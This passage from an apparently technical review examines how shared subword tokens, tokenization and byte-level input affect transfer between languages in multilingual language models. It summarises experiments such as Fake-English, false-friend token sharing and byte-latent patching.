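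Cognates, which are related words with the same meaning, work the same way if they are spelled identically, like "actor" in English and Spanish. "Nation" and "nación" have separate embeddings if the tokenizer keeps them whole, so the model has to learn the connection from context. False friends could do harm. "Pie" is a food in English but means "foot" in Spanish, so one embedding has to serve both meanings and may pull "apple" towards "zapato" ("shoe"). Later layers can still use context to separate the two meanings.

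There are two common ways to measure overlap. Type overlap compares the sets of tokens $V_1$ and $V_2$ that occur in the text of each language:

$$\text{type overlap} = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

Coverage is the percentage of a language's running text that consists of shared tokens. A comma and a rare surname count equally towards type overlap, but the comma adds far more to coverage.

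### Multilingual BERT without shared words

Pires and colleagues found little sign that multilingual BERT needs shared tokens to transfer what it learns from one language to another. They trained models to recognise names in one of 16 languages and tested them in the others. An English-only BERT scored lower when the names in the two languages had fewer tokens in common, and near zero when the languages used different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored 40 to 70% even for pairs with almost no overlap. After learning to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, multilingual BERT labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although Hindi uses Devanagari.

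These results don't refute the anchor hypothesis, because the anchors could already have aligned the languages during pretraining. To test that, researchers had to remove the common tokens before pretraining. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by shifting the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" had the same grammar and content as English but no characters in common with any other language. They then trained bilingual encoders on a second language and either real English or Fake-English. The table shows how well each encoder did the task in the second language after learning it in English or Fake-English.

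| Second language | XNLI, real English | XNLI, Fake-English | Names, real English | Names, Fake-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 |

Removing every word the languages shared lowered scores on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by at most 1.4 points. Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues also scrambled the order of tokens during pretraining, the Hindi score on XNLI fell from 59.6 to 43.1, and the score for recognizing names fell from 62.9 to 2.9.

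In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded that languages need shared layers much more than shared tokens. They added a language prefix to every vocabulary entry, so that English and French had separate tokens for "Paris". This lowered XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for English paired with French, Russian and Chinese. Adding shared tokens by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations helped a little, raising Chinese accuracy from 68.3% to 72.1%. But giving each language its own embeddings and its own copy of the first six of the model's eight layers lowered average accuracy by 29.6 points.

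Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, did without joint training. They trained an encoder on English alone, froze its layers, and learned only new embeddings for a second language. Over the 15 languages of XNLI, including English, the basic version averaged 67.8% and an improved version 70.0%. Encoders trained on both languages from the start averaged 71.1% with separate vocabularies and 70.4% with a joint one. The joint vocabulary was at a slight disadvantage because it had 32,000 entries for both languages together, while the separate ones had 32,000 each.

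### The anchors that were left

None of these experiments removed everything that the two languages had in common. Dufter and Schütze (2020) studied what remained in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. They trained small encoders on a simple English translation of the New Testament and a copy of it. They made the copy by adding 2,048 to each token's number, so token 195 became token 2,243. The two "languages" had the same grammar and the same token splits, but no words in common.

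The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its vectors matched words and sentences with their copies. The original model scored 0.70, although it received no information about which tokens corresponded. They then removed other possible links between the languages.

| Change to the original model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacement of words during training | 0.68 |
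| Separate special tokens, such as the one that hides a word | 0.66 |
| Separate position embeddings | 0.30 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| Separate position embeddings in a much larger model | 0.01 |
| All three changes in a much larger model | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in the copy | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for the two languages | 0.25 |

Position embeddings were the most important of the three links. BERT adds the same position vectors in both languages, so sentences in both start with partly the same input. Random replacement, which is part of BERT's training, can put a token from one language into a sentence in the other. The small model also has limited capacity, and Dufter and Schütze suggest that this pushes it to process both languages in the same way, whereas a larger model has room to process them separately.

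*When is BERT Multilingual?* also found strong transfer between languages and artificial copies of them that kept the same word order but used another script and shared no subwords. Transfer worked about as well as training on the task in the copy itself. The paper therefore concludes that overlap is important only in some situations. It may matter for transfer between related languages with little text. *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (2022) reports that removing all overlap within a language family lowered the score for recognising names from 58% to 17%, and accuracy in classifying texts from 71% to 30%. Its tokenizer, Overlap BPE, therefore favours tokens that a well-resourced language shares with its smaller relatives, even if longer tokens would suit the larger language better.

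### Different tasks, different effects

Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, asked whether the value of overlap depends on the task. They trained encoders on Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Turkish, Spanish and English with four tokenizers, each with 120,000 entries. Two were ordinary BPE and Unigram tokenizers. TokMix combined separately trained tokenizers and merged identical entries, while NoOverlap kept each language's entries separate.

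They measured vocabulary allocation by the average number of characters per token and by how many different tokens a language uses. For overlap, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $d_1(v)$ and $d_2(v)$ are the frequencies of token $v$ in two languages and $m(v)$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v d_1(v)\log_2\frac{d_1(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v d_2(v)\log_2\frac{d_2(v)}{m(v)}$$

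A value of 0 means both languages use the same tokens equally often, and 1 means they share no tokens. To see what the encoders had learned in pretraining, the researchers froze them and trained only a linear classifier for each task.

More subword overlap between languages was associated with better transfer in recognising names, natural language inference (XNLI) and finding translated sentences, but with worse transfer in labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations. This is plausible because false friends and short endings often have different grammatical roles in different languages even when they are spelled the same, whereas a word that is a name in one language is usually a name in the other.

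Within a single language, vocabulary allocation predicted performance on word-level tasks better than token overlap did. Across 20 languages, characters per token had a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy in tagging parts of speech and 0.66 with accuracy in recognising names. The NoOverlap model scored 69.2 on parts of speech, compared with 68.9 for BPE and 57.1 for Unigram, so a model can learn each language's grammar well without sharing tokens between languages.

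But the tokenizers differed in token length as well as overlap. Unigram had the most overlap and, in every language except Chinese, the shortest tokens. Fragmentation may therefore have caused some of the harm that appears to come from overlap.

### Overlap with the same splits

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, removed this confound by splitting the text once and changing only which tokens the languages shared. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. If $O'$ is the set of tokens to share and $N$ is the size of the original vocabulary, each token $x$ in the second language becomes

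$$x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in O' \\ x + N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers changed the numbers that identify the tokens but kept the way the text is split into tokens the same. They used four versions of $O'$: all the tokens that occur in both languages, only those with similar meanings, only those with different meanings, and none.

To compare each shared token's meaning in the two languages, they ran 100 examples of it in each language through the encoder XLM-R and averaged the vectors for each language. They ranked the tokens by the similarity between the two averages and divided the ranking in half. For Spanish, each half had about 22,100 tokens. About 29,000 of the 73,455 shared tokens were in neither half, presumably because they were too rare to supply enough examples.

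They trained 24 models, one for each version of each pair. Each model has 12 layers, uses rotary position embeddings, and was trained to predict the next token on 6.6 billion tokens.

#### What happened to the representations

At layer 6, the researchers compared the vectors of the 500 common tokens with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar. They expressed the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

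When the languages shared all common tokens, the vectors for tokens with similar meanings were 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations more alike across languages than those for false friends. With no shared tokens, the gap was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations. These two versions give the fairest comparison because they treat both groups of tokens the same way. The models learned some correspondences from context alone, but they learned them much better when the languages shared tokens.

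Sharing only the tokens with different meanings had the opposite effect in four of the six pairs. In Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, false friends became more alike than words with the same meaning. In Spanish and German, the groups did not differ. Kallini and colleagues suggest that closely related languages provide more context to correct a misleading link.

This analysis covers only tokens that occur in both languages. The anchor hypothesis also predicts that other words will move closer together, and task results are more informative about that prediction.

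#### Transfer on XNLI and XQuAD

The researchers then fine-tuned each model in English on XNLI and on question answering, and tested it in the second language. Each cell of the table lists XNLI accuracy, then the F1 score on XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Guessing would give about 33% on XNLI. XQuAD has no Swahili version.

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
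|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 / 52.8 | 74.0 / 48.6 | 74.6 / 51.6 | 42.7 / 7.5 |
| German | 69.4 / 45.1 | 70.0 / 45.3 | 69.3 / 41.8 | 35.0 / 5.1 |
| Turkish | 49.5 / 22.2 | 56.1 / 21.2 | 52.3 / 20.4 | 37.8 / 5.7 |
| Chinese | 63.3 / 26.1 | 60.4 / 23.6 | 55.9 / 14.2 | 36.4 / 2.7 |
| Arabic | 61.3 / 29.6 | 61.1 / 29.0 | 49.4 / 9.5 | 32.9 / 6.1 |
| Swahili | 48.2 / – | 49.3 / – | 43.5 / – | 33.8 / – |

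Without shared tokens, XNLI accuracy in German, Arabic and Swahili was close to guessing. English accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% in every version, so the models had learned the task but couldn't do it in the other language.

Arabic gives the clearest evidence that meaning matters. Accuracy was 61.1% with shared tokens that had similar meanings, which made up 9.9% of the Arabic training text, and 49.4% with shared tokens that had different meanings, which made up 8.2%. Many of the useful tokens were English words in Arabic text. Shared tokens that make up a tenth of a language's text can therefore have a large effect, so overlap is a more serious rival explanation for the Arabic results of von Rad and colleagues than the small amount of shared text suggests.

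False friends were usually better than no shared tokens, but they sometimes hurt performance. In Turkish, sharing only the tokens with similar meanings gave an XNLI accuracy almost seven points higher than sharing all overlapping tokens.

Some of the benefit may also come from fine-tuning rather than from a shared representation. Training on English questions directly changes the embeddings of common tokens, and those tokens appear again in the Spanish test. This effect can't easily explain the Arabic result, where the tokens with similar meanings covered only about 10% of the XNLI test. Each version was trained only once, so smaller differences between columns may be due to chance.

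#### Why the earlier encoders did better

The 2019 encoders transferred well without shared words, while these models hardly transferred at all. Dufter and Schütze's experiment suggests a reason. The encoders still had shared position vectors in their input and sometimes saw a random word from the other language. Models with rotary positions don't add position vectors to the input, and ordinary next-token training doesn't replace words at random. The newer models may therefore depend on shared tokens to link languages, which other parts of BERT could partly do. Nobody has tested this by changing these parts one at a time while keeping model size and the rest of training the same.

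### Facts that stay in one language

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used artificial copies to ask whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that "Neltis" is a podcast about the coffee business, and added them to the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Multiple-choice questions then tested whether the model knew each fact. They fitted its accuracy in language A to $n_A$ and $n_B$, the number of times it had met the fact in each language:

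$$\text{accuracy in A} \approx c + b_A n_A + b_B n_B, \qquad \text{CL}_{eq} = 100 \times \frac{b_B}{b_A}$$

Here $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the gains in accuracy from meeting the fact once more in each language, and $c$ is a constant.

A CL$_{eq}$ of 100% means that reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in language A, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. The researchers averaged the score over both directions.

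For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. These languages differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained models on two copies of English with separate token IDs. The scores were −2.6% and −1.5%, which amounts to no sharing. Grammar, script, fragmentation and data quality can't explain the lack of sharing, because they were the same in both copies.

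They next let the copies share some of their vocabulary. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Text covered by shared tokens | Vocabulary shared | CL$_{eq}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 0.1% | −1.3% |
| 29.0% | 0.5% | 43.1% |
| 47.0% | 8% (less frequent tokens) | 51.7% |
| 50.1% | 2% | 59.9% |
| 69.1% | 8% (most frequent tokens) | 66.9% |
| 96.1% | 64% | 89.0% |

Sharing about 330 frequent tokens, 0.5% of the vocabulary, raised the score from zero to 43%. The shared tokens' coverage of the text mattered more than their number, since sharing 8% of the vocabulary helped less than sharing 2% when the tokens in the larger set were less frequent.

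The researchers then used the tokens from the row with 47% coverage as anchors between English and Arabic, replacing the matching Arabic words with English tokens. The score was 1.6%, compared with 51.7% for the copies. Anchors that work well between identical languages can therefore have almost no effect between two real languages, perhaps because Arabic differs in grammar and word use, or because the anchors covered only 35% of its text.

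Gaber and colleagues call separate token spaces a fundamental barrier to sharing knowledge. They suggest that the earlier papers found a common structure across languages, but that such structure isn't enough for knowledge to transfer. The embeddings of their two English copies support this. Matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01, but a single linear map could raise it to 0.56, so the model had learned a similar arrangement of words twice without connecting the two. This doesn't explain the results of Kallini and colleagues, though, because XNLI tests understanding of sentences rather than recall of rare facts.

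The test is also hard because the model has to connect the two versions of an invented name before it can transfer the fact. A second set of facts, about people with common names, gave a similar but noisier result. The researchers compared only the embeddings and output matrices, so the copies could still have similar representations of ordinary words in the middle layers. As in von Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model may align meanings without transferring knowledge.

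### Common pieces without common meaning

Fragmentation raises overlap almost automatically. English "read" and Spanish "arde" ("it burns") have a type overlap of 0 if the tokenizer keeps them whole. If it splits them into letters, their type overlap is 1, because both consist of a, d, e and r, though the words are no more alike in meaning. With byte fallback, even languages in different scripts share tokens. Burmese and Amharic characters both start with the byte E1 in UTF-8, regardless of what the words mean.

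A high overlap score can therefore result from over-segmentation, or from stray words of one language in another language's data. In Kallini and colleagues' data, 61% of the Arabic text consists of tokens that occur somewhere in the English text, probably because English web pages contain some Arabic words.

Gaber and colleagues directly tested the effect of sharing tokens that don't share meanings. In one experiment, two copies of English used the same token numbers, but each number stood for a different piece of text in each copy. Type overlap was complete, yet the score was −2.6%, the same as with no overlap. Writing Arabic in Latin letters also gave it many tokens in common with English, and the score was −0.3%.

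Even when a cognate or name is split into short pieces, its letters can form a recognisable sequence in both languages, and a model that joins the pieces may arrive at the same word. But the model must join them before the anchor carries any meaning. In Hua and colleagues' board-game experiment, the language whose moves were split into several tokens needed more anchors before its representations aligned.

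### Giving translations the same token

If shared meaning makes an anchor useful, researchers can create anchors for languages that have few. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English translation from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order. They added numbers to distinguish Arabic words with the same translation, so software can convert the text back to Arabic without loss.

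In the smaller model, this raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6% and the English–Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. With a shuffled dictionary, the English–Arabic score was 3.0%. The new form needed 30% more tokens per document than ordinary Arabic, partly because of the added numbers. Languages can therefore share more knowledge even when the text of one of them takes more tokens.

The method adds more than the researchers suggest when they say it changes only the tokens. A much larger language model translated about 11 million Arabic word forms to make the dictionary, and the choice of tokens passes those translations on to the new model. Even with this help, the new model gained only about an eighth as much from reading a fact in the other language as from reading it in the same one. The larger new model did no better, at 12.5%.

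Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, tried a related idea on 13 African and Indonesian languages that have little text available. Each language has its own tokenizer with 30,522 entries, but translations of the same English word have the same number in every tokenizer and therefore share an embedding. An extra vector indicates the language of the input. The method also separates false friends. In their example, "burro" would get different numbers in Spanish, where it means "donkey", and Italian, where it means "butter".

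Machine translation matched 61% of the entries. Each remaining number stands for unrelated pieces in different languages, which the extra vector must distinguish. The new encoder's error rate in finding translated sentences was 74.1%, compared with 83.6% for an encoder that used one ordinary tokenizer for all 13 languages. F1 scores on four tests of sentiment, emotion and hate speech rose by an average of 0.9 points. With no task data in the target language, the gains were larger on two of the tests (3.4 and 4.7 points), but one score fell slightly.

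Al Kautsar and Koto can't attribute the gains to common embeddings alone, because the tokenizer also reduced fertility from 1.89 to 1.57 tokens per word and only the new model had the language vectors. They haven't tested how much the vectors contribute. When they started from multilingual BERT instead of training from scratch, the advantage on the four tests almost disappeared, though the new encoder remained slightly better at finding translations.

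### Necessary, helpful or replaceable

BERT-style encoders could share representations across languages without shared tokens, but models that predict the next token seem to need them more. Without any shared tokens, these models transferred little between languages, and those trained on copies of English shared no facts between the copies. However, they were small or trained on far less text than current models.

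Shared tokens clearly help when they are frequent and mean the same thing in both languages. Other links between languages can replace them in favourable conditions. When Gaber and colleagues gave matching tokens in the two copies of English the same starting embeddings, the score reached 78.6% without any permanently shared tokens. Mixing words from both copies in the same documents gave 71.8%. But mixing English and Arabic words gave at most 2.2%, and training the model to represent translations similarly gave at most 2.5%. No substitute yet works nearly as well for real languages in different scripts.

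A tokenizer designer therefore doesn't have to choose between longer tokens and useful anchors for an over-segmented language. Replacing Odia byte fragments with whole Odia words would reduce the language's token overlap with Burmese or Hindi, but the shared fragments carried almost no meaning. Names, numbers and borrowed English words in Odia text could remain common tokens. The choice is harder for closely related languages in the same script, where a longer token may suit one language but hide a stem they share.

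## What models that read bytes show about fragmentation

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It reads text as UTF-8 bytes, so its embedding table needs only 256 rows plus a few for special markers. All languages share these rows, so none can receive too small a share of the vocabulary. The model reads every word longer than one byte in pieces. If the tokenizer causes most of the gap between English and Hindi, the gap should be much smaller in a byte-level model. If the gap remains, script, word structure or training data are likelier causes.

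The comparison isn't completely even, because scripts still differ in bytes per character. Having the same rows also doesn't guarantee a connection between languages. Gaber and colleagues found little or no benefit from shared tokens without shared meanings, and a single byte has hardly any meaning.

If the layer-budget argument is right, concepts should form later in a byte-level model than in a subword model of equal depth, even in English. This delay should vary less between languages than it does with BPE, because English words are split too, but it should still be longest in scripts with many bytes per word. It should also shrink if part of the model combines the bytes before the main layers. Byte-level designs differ mostly in where they combine bytes.

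### Joining bytes in ordinary layers

The simplest design uses ordinary transformer layers to join the bytes. *ByT5* (2021) adapted mT5, a subword model for more than 100 languages, to bytes with as few other changes as possible. Both models have an encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. mT5 divides its layers equally between the two, while ByT5 has three times as many in the encoder as in the decoder: 12 and 4 in the small version, 18 and 6 in the base version, and 36 and 12 in the larger ones. The heavier encoder improved both classification and text generation. The extra encoder layers may have helped because reading bytes takes more layers, but the result doesn't prove this.

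Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, trained small classifiers to identify grammatical properties, such as number, case, gender or tense, from each layer's state at the last token or byte of a word. They tested mT5 and ByT5 on 43 tasks in 17 languages. At the last layer, average accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.9% for ByT5 and 82.6% for mT5. But mT5 already did better than ByT5 at the embedding table, and ByT5 reached a similar accuracy only in later layers.

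This fits the prediction of a delay, but the delay may be short. ByT5 improved most between the embedding table and the first layer. Some lag is unavoidable there because, before any layer has run, the state at the last byte of "children" represents only an "n". A better measure would compare the layers at which the two models stop improving. Because ByT5-base has 18 encoder layers and mT5-base has 12, a later layer in ByT5 may be at the same relative depth as an earlier one in mT5.

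Accuracy at the last layer shows no clear penalty for scripts with more bytes per character:

| Language | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| German | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| Hindi | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| Russian | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| Turkish | 94.8% | 83.7% |
| Arabic | 66.2% | 49.3% |

Hindi characters take the most bytes of any in this table, and Hindi gained the most from bytes, while Turkish, in the Latin script, lost 11 points. Part of the Hindi gain comes from mT5 scoring below 25% on Hindi gender, which lowered its average. The Arabic result comes from a single task. Dang and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each language, so their results can't show whether the models represent the plural the same way in Hindi and English.

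#### Word-like units inside a byte model

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a 28-layer, billion-parameter model that processes every byte separately throughout. They had it copy English strings with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several successive output bytes drew on the same position. The model apparently collected information about each word at these positions, although nothing in its input marked word boundaries.

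They then tested whether the model still needed separate bytes at each depth. A smaller model divided the text into spans of about four bytes. Without retraining, the main model processed one averaged state per span over a chosen range of layers, then returned to single bytes. Performance began to recover when the range started at about layer 17, and it stayed close to normal when the range covered layers 21 to 27. The same procedure hurt a subword model's performance at almost every range of layers.

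These numbers don't establish the layers at which words form, because earlier layers may already contain whole words but still need the separate bytes for spelling or other work. If words formed only at layer 17, the model would have few layers left for meaning, yet Wang and colleagues' byte models beat subword models of equal size on ordinary English tasks. Stored vectors for short byte sequences also help their models before the first layer, much as Engram uses stored vectors for short token sequences.

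### Joining bytes before the main layers

CANINE, an encoder from 2022, joins characters in a small front end. It reads characters instead of bytes, so a Hindi letter counts as one unit. One layer mixes each character with its neighbours, a downsampling step merges every four positions into one, and 12 layers process the shortened sequence. A final layer works on single characters again. The fixed windows ignore word boundaries, so "a cat sat" becomes "a ca", "t sa" and "t". Windows of four bytes would also divide scripts unevenly, holding four English letters but only one and a third Hindi letters.

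Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, let predictability set the groups, which they call patches. A small byte-level model estimates the probability $p(v)$ of each possible next byte $v$ and computes the entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh, gives the rule as

$$H_i = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{new patch if } H_i > \theta$$

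If four bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one byte has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. Entropy is usually high at the start of a word and low near its end, so patches often begin where words do. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) gives an average patch length of about four bytes.

The 8-billion-parameter version of this model (BLT) has one layer in the local encoder that turns bytes into patches, 32 in the global transformer that works on patches, and 6 in the local decoder that predicts bytes. It matched subword models at this scale. One layer, with help from stored byte sequences, therefore seems to be enough to join bytes into patches that the global layers can use. But the global layers may continue joining patches into words, as Llama-2 joins tokens, so the local encoder's depth doesn't show how many layers joining takes.

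H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. Its one-stage version has four layers in the encoder and four in the decoder, with a deeper main network between them. It compares vectors $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$, computed from the encoder's states at neighbouring bytes:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$$

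A new chunk starts when $p_t$ is at least 0.5, that is, when the angle between the two vectors is at least 90 degrees. An extra term in the training loss keeps the average chunk length near a target.

The chunks aren't always words. *SOMBRERO* (2026) found that H-Net tended to place English and German boundaries at the first letter of a word instead of the space before it. In an example from *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a model of this type split "checking" after "ch" and grouped "ecking" with "the". Learned chunks can still match morphemes fairly well. In Persian, *H-Net++* (2025) reports an F1 score for morpheme boundaries of 68.4% for H-Net and 73.8% for a modified version, compared with 31.2% for fixed windows. Persian uses the Arabic script, so learned chunking isn't limited to Latin text. However, a Persian model can't show whether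 the chunks help two languages share features.

### Over-segmentation without a tokenizer

Models that group bytes instead of using a tokenizer can still treat languages unequally. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, trained BLT's boundary model on English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. BLT treated these languages less evenly than an ordinary BPE tokenizer trained on the same text. On average, it split translated sentences into 2.87 times as many patches as the English versions, while the tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that nothing in BLT's rule for starting patches corrects for unequal amounts of training text. A model trained on little Khmer will be uncertain more often when reading it and will start more patches.

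UTF-8 can also make good boundaries hard to detect. After a Hindi consonant, the next character may be a vowel sign or a letter that starts a new written unit. The vowel sign ि is encoded as E0 A4 BF and the letter म as E0 A4 AE. Both start with E0, so a boundary predictor that looks one byte ahead can't tell them apart.

In *The Right Byte First*, Kim (2026) measured the effect in 17 languages with Brahmic scripts, such as Devanagari, Burmese and Thai. Small predictors had to find the boundaries between written units. With one byte of lookahead, their average error was 8.76% in UTF-8 and 0.06% in an encoding that puts the distinguishing byte first. When Kim reversed the byte order in that encoding but kept its length, the error rose to 8.62%. Byte order mattered far more than sequence length for this task.

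#### Converted models inherit the old cuts

*Bolmo* (2025) converted trained subword models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters into byte-level models that performed about as well or better. New local modules turn bytes into patches and back, while the original transformer layers process the patches. During the first stage of training, a boundary predictor learns to split the text where the original tokenizer did.

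The conversion therefore preserves over-segmentation. Kim found that Bwen-8B, which was converted from Qwen3-8B in this way, kept at least 97% of the tokenizer's cuts in each of 18 heavily split languages. Kim calculates that removing only the cuts inside written units would lower the number of patches per character in the 17 Brahmic-script languages from 6.10 to 2.25 times the English rate. A converted model's multilingual score is therefore weak evidence of how models would perform without a tokenizer's cuts.

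*One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model to read bytes, using only Chinese and English text, and then tested it in 22 languages. The converted model could repeat a sentence exactly in all 22, but it correctly answered a simple question about a capital city in only 13. The original model had answered correctly in all 22. Letting the converted model reason first raised its number only to 14. So being able to copy Hindi or Thai bytes accurately doesn't by itself give a model access to what it knew in that language. But the model also had to answer in the language of the question, and its output without reasoning was degraded in 11 languages. It may have understood some of the questions and failed to write the answers. With one question per language, the test can't show which step failed.

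### Evening out the lengths

*MYTE* changes the encoding instead of the model. It gives short byte codes to morphemes, which a program finds in each language without labelled examples. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the original results, text became shorter than in UTF-8 in all 99 languages tested, by 1% in Vietnamese and Chinese and by nearly 70% in Burmese. The highest ratio of any language's text length to that of English fell from 3.5 to 1.7. A ByT5 model using the new codes scored 75.3 on multilingual question answering, compared with 73.2 for ByT5 without them. Either the shorter text or the more meaningful units could explain this gain.

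Equal length may not be the best target for every language. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained separate BLT models for several languages with the same amount of computation and varied the average patch size. The best size was 4.58 bytes for Arabic, 5.67 for Russian and 8.09 for Hindi. The best size for Hindi was 2.18 times that for English, but Hindi text takes 2.6 times as many bytes as English. At these patch sizes, a Hindi sentence would have about $2.6/2.18 \approx 1.2$ times as many patches as its English translation.

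Loss rose in every language when patches were too long or too short, so moving more of the joining out of the main layers does not always help. This fits the finding that Tamil could get worse with longer tokens, although each of these models learned only one language and the measure was again prediction loss.

### Scores across languages

Lee and colleagues also trained four language models, each with 16 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 203 GB of multilingual text. The first three score columns show accuracy on tests of inference, cause and effect, and story completion, where guessing would give 33%, 50% and 50% respectively. The last two show BLEU scores for translation, where higher is better.

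| Input | Training hours | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 68 | 40.6 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 87 | 40.4 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| MYTE | 300 | 42.5 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| BLT | 160 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 10.8 | 11.7 |

MYTE and parity-aware BPE had nearly the same average ratio of units in other languages to units in English (1.23 and 1.24), but they did well on different tests, so similar lengths across languages don't determine the results on their own. MYTE led in inference and translation but scored close to chance on story completion, and it took more than four times as long to train as BPE. Uneven patches don't fully explain BLT's low scores, because it also did much worse than BPE in English (66.1% against 72.3% on one commonsense test). Lee and colleagues suspect that BLT needs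 more training text.

Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for bytes in *Scratchpad Patching*. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on the same 400 billion bytes and ranked them by bits per byte in 200 languages. The model that processed every byte separately had the best average rank, and the tokenizer-based model did poorly.

This result may be weak evidence of understanding. The training text consisted of code, mathematics and natural language from open datasets, so many of the 200 languages were probably rare or absent. The byte model's low loss may therefore come from cautious predictions, which Meister suggests short pieces lead to in unseen languages. The byte model also used about four times as much computation per byte as the tokenizer-based model. In addition, the ranks don't show how large the differences were.

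Other gains come from better access to spelling. Wang and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter models on tasks such as manipulating the letters of words. The byte model scored 99.9% and the subword model 80.8%. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that, in English, models without patches handled characters better than models with patches. But a model can identify every letter in "water" without connecting the word to its Hindi translation.

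### Transfer from one language to another

de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, tested transfer more directly. They trained 10-layer models with 65 million parameters on English, Russian or Chinese, then fine-tuned them on about 6 MB of text in another language. They expressed the benefit as the extra text that a new model would have needed to predict the target language equally well:

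$$D_T = D_E - D_F$$

$D_E$ is the amount of target-language text that a model trained from scratch needs to reach the same loss as the fine-tuned model, and $D_F$ is the 6 MB used for fine-tuning. If the model trained from scratch needs 107 MB, the fine-tuned model's earlier training was worth 101 MB of target-language text.

| Target language | From English | From Russian | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
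| Spanish | 121 MB | 68 MB | 50 MB |
| German | 95 MB | 48 MB | 32 MB |
| Finnish | 77 MB | 51 MB | 50 MB |
| Arabic | 101 MB | 99 MB | 91 MB |
| Korean | 49 MB | 49 MB | 50 MB |
| Japanese | 48 MB | 48 MB | 69 MB |

Related languages or scripts had an advantage in some cases, such as English with German and Chinese with Japanese. But every source language helped every target, and Arabic benefited almost equally from all three. De Souza and colleagues take this as support for a language-neutral component in the models' representations.

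That component may consist of general skills rather than concepts. A new model has to learn to use context, track repetition and recognise general patterns in text, and earlier training in any language could teach this. Training a fourth model on artificial sequences with similar statistics but no meaning would show how much of the benefit comes from such skills. Kallini and colleagues found almost no transfer without shared tokens, but the positive result here doesn't contradict theirs because this method gives the model target-language text before testing it.

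### What else changes with the input unit

Comparisons between byte and subword models are open to objection because the models differ in much more than their input unit, including how their parameters are distributed. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023) notes that the embedding table takes up 85% of the parameters in small mT5 and 0.3% in small ByT5. ByT5's designers made its layers wider to keep the total parameter counts similar, so an advantage for small ByT5 models could come from the larger layers. This difference matters less in large models, where embeddings take up a smaller share of the parameters.

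Computation is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues' byte models had lower loss than their subword models at equal parameter counts, but higher loss at equal training computation. Running the subword model's layers four times over the same input closed most of the gap at equal parameter counts. Most of the byte models' advantage in prediction therefore seems to come from extra processing, which a model can also get without reading bytes.

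The choice of encoding also affects how much text fits in a model's context. All of Lee and colleagues' models used sequences of up to 4,096 units. MYTE encoded the training text as 269 billion units and BPE encoded it as 72 billion, so a full MYTE sequence covered only about a quarter as much text as a full BPE sequence. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this difference by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context.

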